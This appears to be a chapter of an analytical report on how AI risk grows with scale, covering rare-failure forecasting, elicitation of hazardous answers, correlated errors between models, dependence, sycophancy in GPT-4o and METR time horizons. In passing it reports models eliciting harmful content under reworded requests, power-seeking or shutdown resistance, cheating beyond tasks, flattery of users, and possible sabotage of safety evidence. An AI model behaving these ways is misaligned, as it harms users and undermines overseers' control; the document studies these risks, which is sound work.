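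In June, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another recall, of up to 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed freeway construction zones. In November, after California had barred Waymo from its freeways, the company issued a further recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy. A separate recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Waymo reported no injuries from the closed lanes, but its excellent average on surface streets had little bearing on how its cars would behave on a closed freeway.

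School buses are much more common, and with them the difficulty was confirming that a repair had worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported a new federal inquiry into whether a later update had failed too.

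The rule of three shows how long such a check can take. If the rate had been 1.5 violations a week, two weeks without one would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by nine-tenths would take 20 weeks without a violation.

### How to forecast a failure before it happens

The rule of three uses only one fact about each test, whether the system failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test of a language model. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce a refusal 99 times and an unwanted answer the next time. The chance that a query produces a given unwanted behaviour is called the query's elicitation probability, here about 1 percent. If a model is tested once on each of two queries and refuses both, the queries look equally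 safe in a test report, even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 percent and the other of one in a billion.

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk over $n$ queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level, such as 50 percent. It counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
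- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted output if the model answers each query once. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$, this equals $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$, which becomes $1-(1-p)^n$ when every query has the same probability.

The three measures can differ widely for the same model. Suppose 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The worst-query risk is 0.01 percent and no query comes near the 50 percent level, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent.

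In practice, much of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. A large deployment will include more extreme queries than a small test, so the method has to estimate probabilities that nobody has observed. It starts by turning each elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A probability of 1 percent has a score of −1.53, and 50 percent has a score of 0.37. The score rises with the probability and can be any number, so extending a line through the scores always gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

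The next step uses only the ten highest scores in the test. If the test has 1,000 queries, one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with scores above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that at high scores this share falls exponentially, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here $a$ is negative, and ordinary regression on the ten points gives $a$ and $b$. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The theory allows three general shapes for the extremes, and Jones and colleagues chose this one partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. The choice is plausible, but they have to check it against data.

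To forecast a larger deployment, they extend the line. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$. Then

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ(n)+b, \quad\text{so}\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The corresponding elicitation probability is $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

Suppose the line fitted to a 1,000-query test predicts that one query in 100 scores above −2.2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.7. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.01 percent and 0.4 percent. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so one query in 100,000 should score above −0.7, a probability of about 13 percent. A developer who saw only probabilities below 1 percent in the test should therefore expect at least one much more effective query in a deployment of 100,000.

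The last line of the published derivation has $\log n - b$ where it should have $\log n + b$. This appears to be a misprint, because the line before it and the appendix both lead to the plus sign. In the example, $a$ is about −4.6 and $b$ is about −14.7. With the printed sign, the formula gives a probability of 99 percent for one query in 1,000, whereas the fitted line gives 0.4 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

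The main experiment tested whether two Claude models, and the base version of each, would give out information about 19 hazardous substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. From these, Jones and colleagues made test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment. They then compared their forecasts of worst-query risk with the real values. They also made forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

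The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for the baseline. They were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If the forecasts' average error and the 72 percent figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was less than two percentage points.

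Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, and the baseline did so 72 percent of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one tends to overestimate. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the baseline's by only 0.08.

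The advantage was larger for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3. For aggregate risk, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5.

To save computing, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed answer in their main experiment, although a model could give the same information in many other words. They also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked them for useful information. In that more realistic setting, 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

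They also studied harm without a malicious user. Companies often give a model standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and some instructions may make it more likely to seek power or resist being shut down. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions and measured the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about such behaviour. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points for questions where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad answer, which are the cases that most need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

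### Measuring outputs that almost never appear

Extending the line requires knowing the elicitation probabilities. Sampling each query thousands of times takes a lot of compute, but sampling it once can understate the risk and hide differences between models. Angell and colleagues found both problems when they tested 313 harmful requests that used no special tricks. When they took a single answer to each request, with the usual randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them and Qwen to 64 percent.

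Their solution is importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They make a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activity, and take samples from that version. They then count each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. If $p_{\text{target}}(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

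$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 250 of 500 samples, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each one. The original's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is then 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If we instead took 500 ordinary samples from the original, they would probably contain no harmful answers, and by the rule of three the probability could then be as high as 0.6 percent. In their tests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

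The method makes forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues more practical, because it can estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one fixed wording. However, testers need access to the model's internal parameters, and another AI judges which answers are harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimate. The experiments left out models that reason before they answer and conversations with several turns.

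### New users, attackers and much larger deployments

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, and then 1 percent of its use shifts to a new purpose, where it fails once in a thousand. Its overall failure rate rises to about 11 in a million. Over a billion uses, that means about 11,000 failures instead of 1,000. Amodei's speech recogniser would have had this problem with accented speech.

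Testing a model with only one version of each harmful request could miss most of the danger, because even small changes in wording can affect how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a different AI reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, the most effective rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19 percent.

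They then used estimates from 30 percent of the reworded requests to reliably predict the worst results in the other 70 percent. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split could put different wordings of the same request in both.

Attackers are a harder problem because they do not choose queries at random. An attacker who finds a query with an elicitation probability of 1 percent can send it 100 times and have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it works, the attacker can publish it, and thousands of people may use it the next day. The relevant $n$ is then the number of attempts, which depends on the attackers' patience and on whether the developer notices. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers might adapt.

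The size of the extrapolation also matters. Their deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, but a billion uses is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000 test queries. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries because that is only a little farther along a logarithmic plot. But extending a straight line cannot account for a kind of query that the test never included. Suppose the model fails 90 percent of the time on a type of query that makes up one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly contain none of these, and its ten highest scores would come from other queries. A billion uses would contain about 1,000 of them, and about 900 would fail. Waymo's flooded road was a similar case, because driving well on dry streets does not show what a car will do in deep water.

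### What scale means for the three positions

Growth in use gives people who want to study current systems a strong reason to keep measuring after release. Waymo's cars had to drive tens of millions of miles on public roads before the company could show that they caused fewer serious injuries than human drivers. A company can limit the harm by expanding in stages. If the first $m$ uses produce no failures and the next stage has $k$ times as many uses, the 95 percent upper bound on expected failures in that stage is $3k$. A company that doubles its use at each stage should be prepared for six failures, which might be acceptable if they are wrongly refused loans but not if nobody could recover from them.

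For those failures, the evidence favours looking ahead. Developers cannot practically run enough clean tests to show that the failures are rare enough, so they need safeguards that limit the damage even if the model fails. They can also look ahead without guessing what future models will be like, because a company usually knows roughly how many customers it expects next year and can estimate how its present model would behave with that many. These methods offer much less support for detailed predictions about systems that do not exist, because nobody can measure those systems' elicitation probabilities.

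Supporters of thresholds could add one based on the number of uses. Before each tenfold expansion in use, a developer would repeat the forecast and stop expanding if the aggregate risk exceeded a limit it had set beforehand. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would update the forecast with real queries and reduce how far it has to extrapolate. This would work for models that developers run on their own computers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot count its uses or stop them.

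A company with a billion users could test whether the forecasts hold at full scale. Before release, it could choose an unwanted but harmless behaviour, such as answering in the wrong language, and publish a forecast based on 1,000 queries. It could then count the failures after a million, a hundred million and ten billion real queries, and repeat the count using only queries similar to the original 1,000. If the forecast failed only when new kinds of query were included, developers would need to watch for changes in use. If it failed even on familiar queries, the straight line would be the wrong model of the risk.

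## How risk grows with authority, dependence and shared use

Two products with the same number of uses and the same error rate can carry very different risks, because they may differ in authority, dependence and shared use. Feedback can also matter, when an algorithm's output changes conditions from those in which its developers tested it. Any of these factors can make risk grow faster than use.

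### When failures share a cause

Suppose people use an algorithm $n$ times a day and each use fails with probability $p$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the failures of any two uses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is $np$ in either case, but the variance, which measures how much the daily number varies, is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

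The part before the brackets is the variance for independent uses. The brackets contain $n-1$ because each use can fail together with any of the others.

With 1,000 uses a day and a failure rate of 1 percent, there are ten failures a day on average. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so nearly every day has fewer than 20. If the correlation $r$ between failures is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. The number of failures can't fall below zero, so most of that variation must come from a few very bad days. For example, there might be no failures on ten days out of eleven and about 110 on the other.

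If wrongful refusals were independent, a bank whose appeals desk can handle 50 of them a day would almost never fall behind. With the correlated pattern, it would fall behind about one day in eleven, even though the score is just as accurate on average. The bank could also underestimate the failure rate. If it ran 1,000 tests on an ordinary day, it would see no failures and conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate was below 0.3 percent, when it is really 1 percent.

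As use grows, the number of independent failures becomes more predictable relative to its size, because its standard deviation rises only with the square root of use. If failures have a fixed positive correlation, the standard deviation eventually rises in proportion to use, so a bad day at a service a thousand times larger exceeds the average by about a thousand times as many failures. Correlation doesn't change the expected total harm if every failure does the same harm, but it raises the expected harm when failures are worse in combination, as with the hundred banks that shared one score.

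Adding copies of the same model improves a forecast little when their errors are correlated. If $n$ forecasters have errors with correlation $r$, their average is as reliable as that of $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents running the same model bet on the answers to questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a million would be equivalent to only about 1.5. The ten-agent market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

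### How often language models fail together

Customers can try to reduce shared errors by using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, a larger proportion of their remaining errors may therefore be shared.

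Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the job, so not all of these shared rejections were errors.

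Anyone who uses several models as backups for one another needs to know how often they all fail at once, and correlations between pairs cannot show this. For example, suppose three models answer four equally common kinds of question. In the first case, all three models fail on one kind, and a different model fails alone on each of the other three. In the second case, no model fails on one kind, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. In both cases, every model is wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

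In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers all fail on the same problem. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems is a small number, but even the low end of Chen's 95 percent range, 3 percent, is above the prediction.

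Different models may make the same errors because some questions are hard, even if the models are not alike. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for the difficulty of each question in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so they could not distinguish a hard question from a blind spot common to every model. A customer whose three models all fail has no backup in either case, but using more varied models would help only if the models share a blind spot.

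Correlation between errors can also exaggerate how similar models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But two forecasters who answered "50 percent" every time would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would be identical on every question.

Shared errors weaken any safeguard in which one model checks another, because no warning appears when both accept the same falsehood. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance of this as

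$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' chances of accepting a false claim and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. In one set of tests on 15 open-weight models, the correlation averaged 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, moving from the higher correlation to the lower reduces joint acceptance from nearly 10 percent to about 8. Keeping the higher correlation but reducing each model's error rate to 15 percent brings it down to about 7.

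In the tests, pairing models from different families made little difference. With one way of reading the models' judgments, joint acceptance was 8.9 percent for pairs from different families and 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another, it was 8.9 and 8.4 percent. A company choosing a model to check its AI agents should therefore look for accuracy first.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72, and separately whether it is smaller. If both models say yes both times, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors that are consistent across the two questions, such as when both models say that 61 is larger and not smaller.

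### When sharing a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop and can lose its whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can do harm even if no disaster strikes. In its model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

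Suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Each recruiter ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise lists them in random order. The algorithm works the same way but is correct 53 percent of the time. With these invented numbers, the average value of each firm's hire is as follows:

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A's hire | Firm B's hire |
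|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $127,100 | $127,100 |
| Only Firm A | $129,500 | $126,200 |
| Both firms | $126,500 | $126,500 |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm. Firm B then does better by adopting it too, but both end up worse off than before either adopted it. If the firms rank candidates separately, the one that hires second may notice an excellent candidate the other overlooked, but if they share a ranking, it repeats the first firm's mistake.

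In this example the loss is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct more than about 54 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that such a loss is possible for any level of human accuracy, not that it is usually large.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the dangers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call monoculture "less problematic than its critics have supposed". If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether or not the firms share a ranking, and a runner-up at one firm may be the next firm's first choice. A single algorithm can also make discrimination easier to find and correct. They accept that sharing one algorithm loses information, though firms might recover it by combining several. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that, in one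 model of a hiring market, monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

The argument about jobs is less reassuring for loans. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score has no set number of loans to make, so if banks share a score that underrates an applicant, that applicant may be unable to borrow anywhere.

### From advising to acting

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) associates four characteristics with greater agency. The first is directness of impact, the degree to which a system affects the world without a person intervening. For example, a loan officer who reviews a system's refusals makes its impact less direct, because the officer can stop a mistake before it affects anyone. The second is underspecification, which means that people give the system a goal without saying how to reach it. The other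 two are goal-directedness, or acting as if to achieve a measurable objective, and long-term planning, in which decisions depend on one another over time.

A person reviewing the research on a subject can use a search engine or an agent. With a search engine, they type the queries, open the papers and decide what to include, whereas an agent takes the subject and returns a finished review. If the search engine ranks a bad paper highly, the person can discard it after a minute. An agent might build the whole review around that paper, and the person would not see what the agent had left out.

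Working without supervision is not enough to make a system dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots operate without human help but affect only the product they make. The models in AISI's cheating tests, by contrast, could choose their own methods, and some went outside the task.

Giving an AI system more authority can increase risk even if the number of users stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives one answer per request, and one answer in 10,000 is harmful. The company then turns it into an agent that takes 200 actions per request, with the same error rate per action. For the same number of requests, there are now 200 times as many harmful actions as there were harmful answers. If users used to catch nine in ten of the harmful answers but no longer check the actions, 2,000 times as many take effect. The damage may rise by less than that, because many of the actions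 might be easy to undo. Still, user counts will understate the influence of OpenAI's Dots assistants, or of the research agents that already do more work inside the company than its human staff.

A missing reviewer is harder to replace when systems act quickly. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage. Testing each algorithm separately could easily have missed the problem, because it arose from their interaction.

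### When the fallback disappears

The bank might receive 1,000 loan applications a week and have officers who can handle 25 percent more than their usual share in an emergency. If the algorithm decides 200 of the applications and then breaks down, the officers can absorb them all. If it decides 500 and the bank has halved its staff, 375 people have to wait. If it decides 900 and only a tenth of the original officers remain, 875 people have to wait. From the first case to the last, use of the algorithm grows four and a half times, but the backlog after a breakdown grows from zero to most of the week's applicants.

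Competition encourages this dependence, because a bank that keeps spare officers has higher costs than one that doesn't. Critch and Russell compare it to the dependence of some ants on the acacia trees they feed on. The ants lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees.

Critch and Russell extend the idea in a story called "The Production Web". Companies adopt software that manages staff, and those that keep human managers fall behind. Eventually a group of automated companies supply one another with materials, transport and machinery. People become richer for a while, but they can no longer follow what the companies are doing. By the time people want to stop the companies, they depend on them for basic needs.

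The story is fiction, and its least certain step is that the companies stop needing human customers, workers or permission from governments. The earlier steps require only ordinary competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and participation. If AI replaced enough of that contribution, people could lose influence without any AI system suddenly seizing power. How much influence they lost would depend largely on whether votes, property and law still protected people without economic bargaining power.

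Training new officers takes a long time, which is a good reason to look ahead, but the bank doesn't have to predict how the algorithm will fail to keep a fallback. It could switch the algorithm off for a day each year and count how many applications its staff handled correctly. If the number fell from one year to the next, the bank would know its dependence was growing.

### Predictions that change the world

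An influential prediction can change the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Suppose 8 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. A score predicts their default rate, and lenders charge more when the prediction is higher. The larger payments push some borrowers into default, so each percentage point in the prediction adds $s$ points to the actual rate. The score starts by predicting 8 percent, and its developers retrain it on each new set of results. If $s$ is between 0 and 1, the default rate settles at

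$$\frac{8\%}{1-s}$$

If one small lender uses the score, borrowers can go elsewhere, and $s$ might be only 0.05. The default rate then settles at 8.4 percent. If every lender uses it, $s$ might be 0.5, and the rate settles at 16 percent. The score will also predict 16 percent, so an auditor who compares predictions with results will find the score accurate. To discover the effect, the lenders would have to charge some randomly chosen borrowers the ordinary rate and see how many defaulted.

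Critch and Russell describe a more troubling feedback loop in another fictional story. Employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants are likely to be arrested, and turn away innocent people who resemble past offenders. Some of those people become unemployed and steal to meet their basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests appear to confirm its predictions.

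Feedback can also be beneficial. If a hospital's algorithm flags a patient as likely to fall, a nurse may help the patient out of bed and prevent the fall. The prediction then looks wrong because the nurse acted on it. In either case, pre-release test results are a poor guide once many people act on the predictions, so analysts need to study the system in use.

### One update and 500 million users

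OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, involved shared use, dependence and feedback. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding their approval probably made the problem worse.

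The tests before release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. A larger trial with the same measurements might not have helped, because they partly reflected people's approval, which sycophancy can win.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

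OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. Critch and Russell call this type of risk "bigger than expected", meaning harm from AI that its makers did not expect to have a large effect. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The same flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone polishing a poem, so the risk had grown along with people's trust in the product.

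### How far wide use corrects its own faults

The same episode is also evidence for the benefits of wide use. Within days, the public exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company could then correct it for everyone at once. If 500 companies had each built a sycophantic chatbot, each would have had to fix its own.

Suppose a product has $n$ uses a day, a fault appears with probability $p$ per use, staff recognise the pattern after $K$ failures, and the repair takes $D$ days. The number of failures before the fault is gone is then about

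$$K+npD$$

If a fault appears once in a million uses and staff need to see 50 cases to recognise it, that would take about 137 years at 1,000 uses a day, but just over an hour at a billion uses a day. If the repair then takes two days, about 2,000 more failures would occur in that time at the higher rate. Wide use gets the fault fixed much sooner, but more people encounter it before it is fixed.

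A large user base also makes repairs cheaper per person. A $10 million safety project costs two cents per user with 500 million users, but $10,000 per user with 1,000. A big company can therefore afford to look for rarer faults, though it may not do so.

This correction works best when people notice the harm and complain. It works less well when they enjoy the answers that harm them, or when the damage is a slow loss of skill that nobody reports. It cannot help after an irreversible failure.

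### Rules that use influence as a trigger

Some laws already impose extra duties on services because of how many people they reach. The EU's Digital Services Act sets the threshold at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The Commission adjusts this threshold if the population changes by at least 5 percent, according to Article 33 as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

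On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, well above the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. But the duties apply to search, which is only part of what people use ChatGPT for, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Someone who asks it for personal advice without a search may therefore fall outside the rule's main focus.

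A user count is easy to check, but it leaves out authority and dependence and can miss shared use. If 100 companies each built a service with a million users on the same model, a single flaw could reach 100 million people even if no service exceeded the user threshold.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering that case because it applies to the underlying model. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission also considers the number of end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to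 the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. Autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power agents, according to the Service Desk's guidance.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. The concern is that such systems could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a system might interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. Such a system could do more damage with a few thousand users than a chatbot with millions.

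This threshold covers authority and dependence better than the European user count, but it has no number, so the company has to judge when people rely on a system "highly". Regulators could make that judgment easier to check by asking developers for three figures each quarter: how many actions their agents take without approval, how many products depend on each model, and how much of their work customers can still do with the model switched off. A sharp rise in either of the first two or a fall in the third could then trigger a new safety review, even if the model had not changed.

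## How well AI progress has been forecast, and when it has surprised

A company can count what its agents did last quarter and review its safeguards if the number has jumped. But a safeguard that takes a year to build has to suit the systems people will be using by then, so planning it requires a forecast. Most forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend. The best-known is the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

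### How METR measures a time horizon

METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones whose results a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task, because the square root of 1 × 4 is 2.

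An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$, an agent would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

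GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. GPT-5's chance of success at that length was about even overall, but it varied by task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be faster.

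### Which trend to extend

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks were the least certain, because METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

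The choice of trend makes a large difference to forecasts only a year ahead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each of METR's trends from there gives three forecasts for November 2026.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
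| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

METR published new measurements that month. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the trend since 2023 gave an excellent forecast. The long-run trend predicted half the reported length, and the trend since 2024 predicted more than double the reported length.

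Some of that accuracy was luck. METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the middle forecast could have been anywhere from 20 to 84 hours. METR also changed its tasks again in the meantime.

### When a model passes most of the tests

METR had to change the tasks because models were solving too many of them. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need some tasks that it usually fails. In February 2026 METR estimated this length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein warned the figure was "extremely noisy". The following month, METR (2026) disclosed that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

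The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These additions let METR keep measuring time horizons but made the new horizons harder to compare with the old ones.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including people who tried a task and failed. An error the size of the usual difference between two people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time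 would stay the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the doubling time. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to the best people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

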